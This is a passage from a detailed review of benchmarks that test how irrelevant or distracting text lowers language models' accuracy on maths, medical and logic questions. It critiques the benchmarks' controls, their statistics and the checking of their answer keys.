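| Number of different size | 74.6% | 69.6% |

The topic of the sentence mattered most for both models. The choice of person affected only code-davinci-002, and the size of the number made little difference to either.

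Models often used the number from the distracting sentence in their calculations. In one problem Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When the problem also gave her mother's monthly rent as $10, code-davinci-002 subtracted that too and answered $66. In other cases the model made an error without using the added number. Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When the problem also mentioned something her neighbour buys every 10 months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

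Part of the fall from 95.0% to 72.4% may not be due to distraction. With the same prompt, the model solved only 60.3% of GSM8K's development problems, so the 100 chosen problems were unusually easy for these methods, and some were probably included only because of lucky correct answers. Almost any change of wording would make the model get a few of those wrong. GSM-IC has no version with a neutral sentence added, which would have shown how many. The gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences is more reliable, because GSM-IC adds both kinds to the same problems.

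### A clause that seems to matter

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used additions that are less obviously irrelevant than a shoe size in a question about fairground tickets. The team, based mainly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seems relevant but calls for no operation, hence "no-op".

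In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is

$$44 + 58 + 2 \times 44 = 190.$$

Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B took the five small ones away from Sunday's total and answered 185.

Another problem is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies that cost $291, with the added detail that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The reasoning model o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. This error is harder to excuse than the kiwi error because the question is explicitly about today's price.

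| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The paper reports drops of "up to 65%", with the largest for Phi-3-mini. The figure seems to be in percentage points, measured from the model's score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K. The proper comparison is with the same templates without the added clause. By that measure, the model's score falls by 62.7 points, a 78% drop in the number of questions it answers correctly.

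Some of the scores for smaller models look unreliable. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores, 25.6% without the clause and 8.7% with it, although they scored very differently on GSM8K itself. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reran the questions without the clause and got 47.7% for Gemma-7b and 22.8% for the instruction-tuned version. Its result for Gemma2-27b-it was 87.6%, close to the original figure.

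Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to help the models with worked examples. Their usual prompt contained eight solved GSM8K problems. In one experiment they replaced these with eight solved versions of the question they were about to ask, with different numbers and no added clause. For the kiwi problem, the model would see eight correct totals for Oliver's three days of picking before being asked the version that mentions small kiwis. For the models in the main comparison, scores stayed within the normal variation. Some models that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a good deal, which the researchers call notable but do not explain.

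In a second experiment, the eight examples came from other GSM-NoOp questions, and each included a solution that ignored the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Shi and colleagues found that an example containing a distractor helped on GSM-IC, so the type of clause or the models may explain the different results.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models probably do not reason formally. They think the models match a problem to similar ones from training and copy the steps, so that a mention of a discount, for instance, leads them to multiply even when they shouldn't. The kiwi error fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the model treats the small kiwis as relevant because people usually include details in a problem for a reason. The second experiment counts somewhat against the simpler account, since eight examples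 of ignoring such clauses should have corrected the error if it were right. But the paper describes that result for only two small models, and small models may be poor at learning from examples of any kind.

### Newer models on rebuilt questions

Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so later researchers have had to write their own. For *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 added clauses to published template questions, using the original paper's examples as a guide, which produced 945 usable items. In March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy on these items as models had lost in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 items passed. On those, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

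The article presents this as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But the original study also tested GPT-4o, and the rerun used the version that was current at the time of that study. If its losses also disappear, the cause must be the questions rather than progress since 2024. The test could also easily miss a modest effect, because with only 117 questions, the standard error for a model that gets 95% right is about 2 points.

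A larger reconstruction does find an effect and partly explains it. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, Qu and Gomes (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three clauses for each template and chose one by hand. They then wrote two neutral clauses to go with it, one that repeats the same numbers in a purely descriptive remark and one that contains no digits. They padded the shorter texts with phrases such as "as noted" to equalise the lengths. Each condition has 5,000 questions, and the models wrote out their steps.

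| Added text | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral clause without digits | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral clause with the same numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Clause that seems relevant | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra text by itself lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by about one point. The unneeded numbers lowered it by another 4.3 points, and the clause's apparent relevance by a further 11.8, roughly 70% of the total loss. A third model, Qwen-2.5-14B, showed the same order, losing 0.5, 2.1 and 15.6 points with the three kinds of clause. All three models date from 2024, so these results don't show how the newest models would do. They do suggest that models have become better at ignoring plainly irrelevant sentences since 2023, when even off-topic ones lowered code-davinci-002's score by about 14 points. That comparison is rough because the problems and prompts differ.

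In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Dipta and Kar (2026) present a recent successor to GSM-IC called DistractMath-BN. They object that earlier work used random or unrelated sentences, and they wanted distractors based on the original problem. The objection is a little unfair to GSM-IC, which has as many on-topic templates as off-topic ones for each problem. DistractMath-BN contains 3,685 maths problems in Bangla with three types of distractor. Some give a quantity that belongs to somebody else. Others describe a property that the question doesn't ask about, such as the weight of apples in a problem about their number. The rest describe events that change nothing, such as a plan that nobody carries out. Quantities belonging to other people caused the most errors.

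With distractors added, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one part of the benchmark. The two reasoning models, versions of Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points. On the other part, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 3,662 tokens per problem instead of 2,074, but its accuracy still fell from 88.0% to 70.5%. Writing more is therefore not enough to prevent distraction, at least in small models. The problems contain 2.7 distractors on average, so these losses are not the effect of a single sentence. The test is also in Bangla, which may exaggerate the difficulty for models trained mostly on English.

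### Medical questions

In arithmetic questions, a distractor usually causes errors by including an irrelevant number that the model uses in its calculation. Medical questions allow a different error, in which an irrelevant word suggests a wrong diagnosis. Patients say many things unrelated to their illness, and software that drafts notes from recorded consultations may pass some of them on to a model.

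Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues tested this with MedDistractQA in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025). They started from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient's symptoms and test results, then asks for the most likely cause. For each question, they took a medical term from one of the wrong answers and had GPT-4o write a sentence using that term in a way that had no clinical significance.

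The dataset has two versions. In the first, the added sentence uses a clinical term in a non-clinical sense, such as a remark that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. In the second, the term keeps its medical meaning but applies to a person or animal other than the patient, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

In one example of the first kind, the question asks what sort of virus would explain a six-year-old boy's painful urination and cloudy, red urine. One of the wrong options is a virus with single-stranded DNA. In the added sentence, the patient jokes that the plot of a favourite mystery novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose that option, even though it also wrote that the virus it was referring to doesn't usually cause urinary infections.

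In an example of the second kind, a drowsy man with slurred speech smells of alcohol but has a low blood alcohol level. His aunt mentions a friend who carries sweets because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed the man with low blood sugar, and its explanation cited the sweets, although they belonged to his aunt's friend.

Vishwanath and colleagues tested 29 models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several that other developers had trained further on medical text. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

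| Type of model | Number tested | Clinical word in another sense | Someone else's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, general | 18 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Open, medical | 3 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Individual models lost between 2.2 and 17.8 points with the first kind of sentence and between 1.3 and 17.9 with the second. Models that did better on the original questions tended to lose less, and the proprietary reasoning models lost the least. That may largely explain why proprietary models look so much more robust. The test included only three medical models, which is too few to show whether medical training helps.

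Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 10.1 points on questions about diagnosis but rose by 2.2 points on legal and ethical ones. This may be because the name of a disease is a plausible answer to "what is the cause?" but not to a question about consent.

### Control and realism

GSM-IC is the most useful of the three datasets for finding out which property of a distracting sentence causes errors, because it varies topic, names and numbers separately. GSM-NoOp varies the names and numbers in the problem itself, which guards against results that depend on one set of figures. But the original study had no neutral clause for comparison, so it could not separate the effect of the clause's meaning from that of its length or its numbers. Qu and Gomes solved this problem by adding neutral clauses, and other test builders could do the same with little effort.

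MedDistractQA needs a similar control. Each of its distracting sentences contains a term from a wrong answer, and it has no comparison set with medical terms that appear in none of the options. The results therefore can't show whether models are distracted by medical vocabulary in general or only by words that match an option. A patient's small talk will rarely name one of the diagnoses under consideration, so the measured losses are probably larger than ordinary conversation would cause.

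None of the three datasets uses distracting sentences from real users. Those in GSM-IC are grammatical but often strange. In one, Maria's neighbour buys shampoo for Maria's neighbour, and the templates could also produce a shoe size of 5,000. The clauses in GSM-NoOp are closer to natural speech, since people do mention details such as some of the fruit being small, but these remarks are odd in a school maths problem, where readers expect every detail to matter. Vishwanath and colleagues had real consultations in mind, but they describe their own sentences as "comically irrelevant" and acknowledge that text written by one model may not capture the range of what patients say.

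They also ran a test with real text, replacing the distractor with the paragraph from a standard medical textbook that best matched each question. This gives some idea of how far results from invented sentences carry over. The effect ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. Models that lost more on MedDistractQA tended to lose more here too, but the link was weak. Losses on the invented sentences accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the change in score with textbook paragraphs ($r^2$ was 0.17 for one version of the dataset and 0.18 for the other). The comparison is imperfect because some of the paragraphs must have contained useful evidence, but it is a reason not to use MedDistractQA scores to predict the effect of other kinds of text.

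Distracting sentences are crafted attacks if a model's failures guided the choice of wording. The published procedures for GSM-IC and MedDistractQA involve no such feedback. GPT-4o wrote the medical sentences and was later among the models tested, but nobody kept only the sentences that fooled it. It is unknown whether model failures guided the wording in GSM-NoOp. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out that the original paper doesn't explain whether people or a model wrote the clauses, or how they were checked. If the researchers tried several clauses per template and kept the most damaging, the drops of up to 65 points would be closer to a worst case than to an average.

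A test builder who wants both control and realism could combine the two approaches by inserting randomly chosen remarks from real consultations into exam questions with known answers. This would show how ordinary digressions affect a model's answers. Inserting a neutral sentence of the same length at the same point instead would show how much of the effect comes from adding any text at all.

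## Varying the amount of irrelevant information

A test with one added sentence can show that a model is distractible, but a model in use may read dozens of irrelevant statements. To measure how errors grow with the number of such statements, a tester needs many versions of the same problem that differ only in the amount of irrelevant material. Writing these by hand is slow, and each added sentence could accidentally change the answer. Several groups have therefore written software that generates problems from a formal structure, which specifies in advance which information affects the answer.

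### Building a problem from a graph

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, introduced a benchmark called GSM-DC. Their software makes each problem in four steps:

1. Generate a graph of quantities. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so no quantity depends on itself.
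2. Fix the solution path, which is the ordered list of quantities that leads to the one in the question.
3. Attach distractor nodes off the path. Arrows may run from the path to a distractor but never back, so no distractor can affect the answer.
4. Turn each node into a sentence using a template, shuffle the sentences and add the question.

The paper's small example has a solution path of three quantities. In plainer English than the templates produce, they are:

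- A, the number of T&T supermarkets on the Arts Campus, which is 3.
- B, the number of Zion Markets in the Science Park, which is one more than A.
- C, the number of meat markets on the Arts Campus, which is four times B.

The question asks for C and includes two distractors. D, the number of seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus, is the sum of A, B and C. E, the number of T&T supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, is 4.

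GSM-DC keeps the numbers small by working modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. B is 3 + 1 = 4, and C is 4 × 4 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 1. D depends on everything on the path, but a solver can ignore it because nothing on the path uses it. The software can make the problem noisier by adding nodes like D and E, and harder by lengthening the path.

### Scoring the working as well as the answer

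Since the software knows the path, it can check a model's whole written solution. Each solution gets 0 or 1 on three scores:

- **Step accuracy** requires every equation to be arithmetically correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- **Path accuracy** requires the solution to include every necessary dependency and no extraneous quantity. Arithmetic errors don't matter.
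- **Final-answer accuracy** requires the last number to be right.

Three possible solutions to the supermarket problem show how the scores differ.

| Solution | Steps | Path | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 3, B = 4, C = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 3, B = 4, C = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 3, B = 4, C = 1, D = 3; the answer is C = 1 | probably 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows that the definition of step accuracy is ambiguous. The solution there meets the printed definition because all its equations are correct. But Yang and colleagues describe path accuracy as the more lenient of the two scores, which is true only if a solution also fails on step accuracy when it includes an unnecessary quantity. If so, a fall in step accuracy includes some solutions whose only fault is a harmless extra quantity.

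### From one distractor to fifteen

Yang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on problems with two to five reasoning steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. The prompt contained five solved examples and a background section listing which quantities could depend on which. (They also trained a small model on such problems, which made it more robust.)

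All six models became less accurate as the number of distractors rose. On five-step problems, increasing the distractors from 1 to 15 cut step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Both drops are far larger than sampling error would produce with 100 problems. GPT-4.1 lost nearly all its correct solutions, and Grok-3-Beta lost a little over half.

The sums are easy, and a single distracting sentence is unlikely to be the main cause of the low starting scores. The arithmetic is unusual, the English is stilted, and one slip anywhere makes the step score zero. The prompting experiment has no condition without distractors, so it can't show how much of the initial failure rate comes from the format.

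Final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the strict solution format the models learned from the five examples. Two other reasons seem at least as important. Computing an irrelevant quantity along the way doesn't make the final answer wrong, and a random guess among the five possible answers is right 20% of the time. The step scores therefore don't measure how often the final answers are wrong.

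### A fitted law that doesn't match the data

Yang and colleagues summarise their results with a power law. If $m$ is the number of distractors and $E(m)$ the error rate, then roughly

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta},$$

where a larger exponent $\delta$ means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta they report an exponent of about 0.11 at two reasoning steps and 0.49 at five, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems.

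The second exponent is inconsistent with the accuracies they report for the same model. Grok's step accuracy of 43% with one distractor and 19% with fifteen means that its error rate rose from 57% to 81%. A power law through those two points has the exponent

$$\delta = \frac{\ln(81/57)}{\ln 15} \approx 0.13.$$

With an exponent of 0.49, fifteen distractors would multiply the error rate by $15^{0.49}$, or about 3.8. A starting error rate of 57% would then rise above 200%.

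The paper doesn't mention the mismatch or describe how the researchers fitted the curve. Perhaps they used a different score, such as final-answer accuracy. An exponent of 0.49 is possible only if the error rate with one distractor is below about 27%, which could be true of final answers. Or they may have fitted the odds of an error (the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right), since odds can grow without limit. That would give 0.43 for Grok, which is close to the reported value, but 1.05 for GPT-4.1, whose slope they describe as similar to Grok's. Neither explanation is satisfactory. Until someone refits the data, the accuracies at each number of distractors are safer to use than the exponents, and the claim about longer problems needs other evidence.

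### Filling most of the input

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, found no such effect of problem length. They used GSM8K problems and a far larger amount of irrelevant text. After each question, they added Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, filling up to 90% of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once).

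Across the ten models tested this way, accuracy fell by an average of 55.9 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points and Gemma-2-27B lost 83.9. The reasoning model o1-preview lost only 3.6, or two questions out of 56. When the researchers instead had each model add a few harmless details to the question, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across all thirteen models in the study.

The losses varied little with the number of steps in a problem, which seems to contradict GSM-DC. But the 56 problems were spread over many lengths, with only a handful at each, too few to detect a moderate trend. The researchers also drew a new sample of problems for each experiment, so the comparisons are not matched pairs, and a difference of two questions means very little.

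Faulty reasoning accounts for only part of the large average loss. In about 30% of cases the models gave no answer, often because they fell into endless repetition or recited the documents. Llama-3.1-8B never answered. The prompt also introduced the documents as context that "you may find useful", which invited the models to use them, and the question was far from the end of the input. Because context windows differ in size, some models also had to read much more than others. The study shows that o1-preview could cope with conditions in which most models of its time failed, but it can't establish which of those conditions caused the failures.

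### Irrelevant rules in logic problems

Logic problems allow cleaner tests of how the amount of irrelevant information affects models, since software can add any number of rules without changing the relevant ones. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models a chain of four rules, such as "if X0 then X1" and "if X1 then X2", told them that X0 was true, and asked whether X4 was true. They mixed in irrelevant rules about other symbols, doubling the number from 1 to 128. All the names were random strings, so the models could not rely on knowledge of the world.

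Fifteen of the sixteen models stayed at 95% accuracy or better through 32 irrelevant rules, and nine did so through 128. Llama-3.1-8B scored 90% at 32 rules. DeepSeek-R1-14B fell to 65% at 64 rules, and five others dropped below 95% at 128, where the lowest score was 80%.

Each score comes from only 20 problems, so the exact breaking points are unreliable. A perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%. A model with a true accuracy of 97% at every level would have about a 64% chance of falling below the threshold on at least one of the eight levels. The researchers stopped testing most models once they fell below the threshold.

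A more serious weakness is that the correct answer is always "True", so a model that tends to answer "True" will look robust. In another part of the study, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven models without reasoning training scored almost zero and usually answered "True". This tendency may partly explain their good scores with 128 irrelevant rules.

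*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by making "True", "False" and "Unknown" equally common. Its distractors are also harder to dismiss, because each distracting rule shares at least one property with the rules that matter. In the previous test, the distracting rules never mention the symbols in the chain, so a model can discard them by matching names. QMFOL's software either copies a real rule and replaces one of its properties with a new one, or links an existing property to between one and four new ones. For example, if a real rule is that students who have passed the exam and are taking the final-year course can graduate, a distractor might be that students who have passed the exam and play chess can graduate. This distractor doesn't affect the answer if the premises never establish that anyone plays chess.

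A language model translates the rules into English sentences about a topic such as food or university life. Software then checks that the label is still correct after the translation. The benchmark has 576 problems at each of five distractor levels, and the table shows accuracy at four of those levels.

| Model | No distractors | 5 | 10 | 20 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 0.9 |
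| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 82.1% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 63.0% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 66.1% | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 69.6% | 62.0% | 50.3% | 26.4 |

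The declines for the strongest models are small enough that they could be due to chance. Gemini-3.1-Pro went from 2 errors without distractors to 7 with 20 distractors, and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning went from 11 to 21. Both models were close to a perfect score, so harder problems might still reveal a weakness. Turning reasoning on greatly reduced the decline for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a small decline, because Qwen3-32B also used it and declined more than any other model.

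Some answers changed from wrong to right when distractors were added. Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking. But they scored only one response to each problem, and several of the models sample their output at random, so some answers would have changed from wrong to right, and others from right to wrong, even without distractors.

The two logic tests differ in many ways, but they suggest that the number of distractors matters less than how closely they resemble the information needed to answer. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it also varies similarity while keeping the number of distractors fixed. Very similar distractors lowered accuracy on mathematics problems and especially on analogies, where each one suggested a competing rule. They did not lower accuracy on a task in which the names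 in the question identified the relevant chain of facts.

### Separating irrelevance from length

Every added distractor also makes the prompt longer, so these tests need the kind of control that Qu and Gomes used for single clauses, here neutral filler as long as all the distractors together. If $A_0$, $A_F$ and $A_D$ are the accuracies on the original problems, with filler and with distractors, the total loss splits into two parts:

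$$A_0 - A_D = (A_0 - A_F) + (A_F - A_D).$$

Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of what the distractors say for Qwen3-32B, the model that had lost the most accuracy. Problems with twenty distractors were 603 tokens longer on average than those with none, so the researchers added 600 tokens of "Unimportant Content" to the original problems. Accuracy was 76.74% on the originals, 75.69% with the filler and 50.35% with the distractors. Length therefore accounted for 1.05 percentage points of the loss and content for 25.34.

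The result is convincing for short prompts, with two reservations. The filler came in one block at the end, whereas the distractors were shuffled among the real rules, and the filler was labelled as text to ignore. A stricter control would scatter rules about unrelated properties through the problem, much as Islam and colleagues did, which would also keep the number of rules equal.

In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) lengthened prompts from 256 to 2,048 tokens by adding passages from other questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD. They present this as isolating the effect of length, but the amount of irrelevant text grew along with the length. Without a control that separates the two, either could have caused the drops.

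Length may matter more when prompts are much longer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens between the facts of a problem and the question. At the greatest length, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

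Blank space, however, is a poor neutral filler. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K while Gemini gained 6.2. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions and scored well below random guessing, which suggests that many of its replies contained no usable answer.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking is not a fair control either, because it leaves long gaps in the position numbering that do not occur in training. Liu tested this with a lookup task in which the model has to give a code stated in the prompt, for example "The secret code of the river is 4821". With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%.

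Liu's other main finding is that competing statements greatly reduce accuracy. This has limited relevance to distractors, because most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a second, different code. These statements fail the invariance test, since nothing in the prompt indicates which code is correct. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without such conflicts, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

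A lookup task requires hardly any reasoning, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions that Du and colleagues had used, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with blank space. The apparent drop due to length ranged from 1.6 to 23.1 points, depending on the filler.

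Irrelevant text can also change how much a model writes before it answers. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems, and the models wrote shorter reasoning. In QMFOL, distractors made the models write more. This is probably because a model needs some reasoning to dismiss a rule that resembles the real ones, but not to dismiss a scene from Shakespeare.

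Instead of adding filler, *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) keeps the total length fixed and changes what the text contains. Each prompt, of up to 128,000 tokens, has one passage with the answer. A growing share of the other passages is replaced with hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer, found here by keyword search. The first replacements did much of the damage. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, the first 10% of hard negatives caused 58% of the total loss. That 10% is still a lot of text, roughly a hundred passages in the longest prompts.

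They also shortened the prompts by removing either hard negatives or random Wikipedia passages. As the prompts shrank to about 47,000 tokens, both methods improved accuracy by nearly the same amount. Removing hard negatives worked better only when almost all of them were gone. The runs that removed random passages are more informative about length because the number of hard negatives stayed constant. In those runs, removing plainly irrelevant text helped models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, even though 600 tokens of filler had barely affected Qwen3-32B.

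## Checking that the correct answer stays the same

All of these results depend on an answer key. If an added sentence changes the correct answer and the tester keeps the old key, the tester will mark a model wrong for reading the question properly and count an error in the test as distraction.

Changing one word in a distracting sentence can change the correct answer. In a worked example that Shi and colleagues put in some of their prompts, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. The question is "How many apples do they have together?" The answer is 12, with or without the sentence about Liz. But if Liz had 4 apples, most readers would take "they" to include her, and the answer would be 16. A tester who kept 12 as the key would then mark 16 wrong and reward a model for ignoring a relevant sentence.

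The possible damage is easy to calculate. Suppose a model scores $A$ on the altered questions, and a share $f$ of them have a faulty key. Its accuracy $a$ on the sound questions must satisfy

$$\frac{A-f}{1-f} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{A}{1-f}.$$

The lower limit applies if the model was marked correct on every faulty question, and the upper limit if it was marked wrong on all of them. With $A$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, $a$ is between 89.5% and 94.7%. If the model scored 95% on the original questions, faulty answer keys could account for nearly all of the apparent five-point drop. Checking therefore matters most when the measured effect is small, as it often is for strong models.

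### A checking procedure

1. Solve the altered question from scratch, taking the added text seriously, and write down the answer before looking at the key.
2. Look for a second reasonable reading. Likely places are pronouns, totals that might include something new, and conditions that begin with "if" or "assuming". Work out the answer that each reading gives.
3. Have people answer both versions without seeing the key. Each person should get only one version of any question, because seeing both gives away which sentence is the addition.
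4. Discard the question if people split between two readings. If they agree on a new answer, relabel it.

The people in step 3 should solve the question, not just approve the answer key. Their wrong answers are also useful, because a second reading of the question produces the same "wrong" number repeatedly, while careless slips produce different ones. The panel needs to be large enough to catch a second reading. If one reader in five would take it, there is a 33% chance that nobody on a panel of five will, and an 11% chance with a panel of ten.

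If added wording changes a question's correct answer, the relabelled question no longer contains a distractor, so it can't stay in the main test. It can still serve as a control, because a model that ignores all added wording will get it wrong.

Testers should finish these checks before they see any model's answers. If they recheck only the questions that models failed, they will find only the faults that lowered scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues did one of their checks on GSM-Symbolic after the evaluation, when they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This is a good way to catch a plainly wrong answer key. But with more than 20 models in the study, an ambiguous question could easily pass, since only two of them had to answer according to the intended reading.

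### The argument from conversation

People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a listener who hears an apparently pointless remark will look for a way it could be relevant. School maths strengthens this habit because textbook problems seldom contain anything unnecessary. According to the review *Word problems* (2015), extra information lowers pupils' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. A model trained on human writing may have learned the same expectation. If so, some of its errors are sensible guesses about what the writer meant and don't show that it can't reason.

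The usual reply is that the literal question still has only one answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues give this reply in the captions to two examples in their appendix, and it is more convincing for one than for the other.

The first is the problem about Liam's school supplies, which cost $291. It asks how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". Because "assuming" normally introduces something the solver needs, a reader might decide that the listed prices were last year's and raise them, which gives 291 ÷ 0.9, or $323.33. According to the caption, the question clearly gives current prices. But o1-preview's answer is wrong under any reasonable reading, because it lowered the total to last year's cost instead of giving the amount to pay now.

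In the other example, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3. "We" buy ten of each. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, if we plan to donate three loaves and two muffins? Taken literally, the answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini removed the donated items first and answered

$$7 \times 9 - 8 \times 3 = 39.$$

According to the caption, the donation is irrelevant to the price difference. That is true of the question read literally, but that reading gives the "if" no purpose. Someone who thought the question was about the food we keep would answer $39. This question should be discarded unless nearly everyone who answers it without seeing the answer key says $60. The paper reports no human answers, so readers can't tell whether people would agree on $60.

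An error is therefore excusable under the argument from conversation only if the model's answer is correct for a question the writer might plausibly have meant. The kiwi problem is a borderline case because a reader could suppose that undersized fruit doesn't count, though nothing in the question suggests it.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a critique of such items, reports that the accuracy losses nearly disappeared on the few rebuilt questions whose clauses were judged irrelevant. Many of the errors on the full set may therefore have come from clauses that a reader could reasonably use in solving the problem.

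One way to test the argument is to tell the model that some information may be irrelevant. When Shi and colleagues told code-davinci-002 to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", its accuracy on GSM-IC rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. This suggests that an expectation of relevance was not the main cause of that model's errors. But the instruction doesn't identify the irrelevant information, so a reader who thinks the donated bread matters will still subtract it. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against the argument when the added text is a remark about shoe sizes than when it is a clause like the one about the bread.

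### Checking by hand, by construction or by model

Templates make checking by hand practical, as with GSM-IC, because one template covers many versions of a problem. But the checker usually knows which sentence is meant to be irrelevant, which makes it hard to notice a reading in which that sentence matters. Checking only a sample can also miss faults. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed a random ten of the 50 versions of each basic template, so they had an 80% chance of missing a fault that appeared in only one version.

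The software behind GSM-DC and QMFOL checks answers by construction, which removes human error from the logic but guarantees the answer only for the formal problem, not for its English wording. In a graph of quantities, Liz's apples could be a separate node with no arrow to the total, but the word "they" in the English version would still include them. Generated problems can avoid this by naming every quantity in full, though this makes the prose stilted.

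A model judge can check thousands of free-form additions cheaply, but the results depend heavily on its instructions. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one in a search for text that makes models fail multiple-choice questions. The items are therefore crafted attacks, but ordinary distractors need the same check. One model wrote sentences that hinted at a wrong option. The researchers then told the judge to act as a linguistics expert, showed it both versions of the question, and asked whether "the irrelevant distractions" would alter the answer to the original. They told it to reply "Yes" if the answer was unaffected and "No" if it was affected.

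This prompt has several faults. Its wording describes the additions as irrelevant, which is what the judge is supposed to decide. The replies are also reversed, so "Yes" means that the additions would not alter the answer. Most importantly, the prompt leaves out the answer options and the key. In one item, the question is what is made of minerals, and the added text states that many complex machines rely on minerals for their components. This seems harmless without the options, which include "car engines" as well as the intended answer, "Stonehenge".

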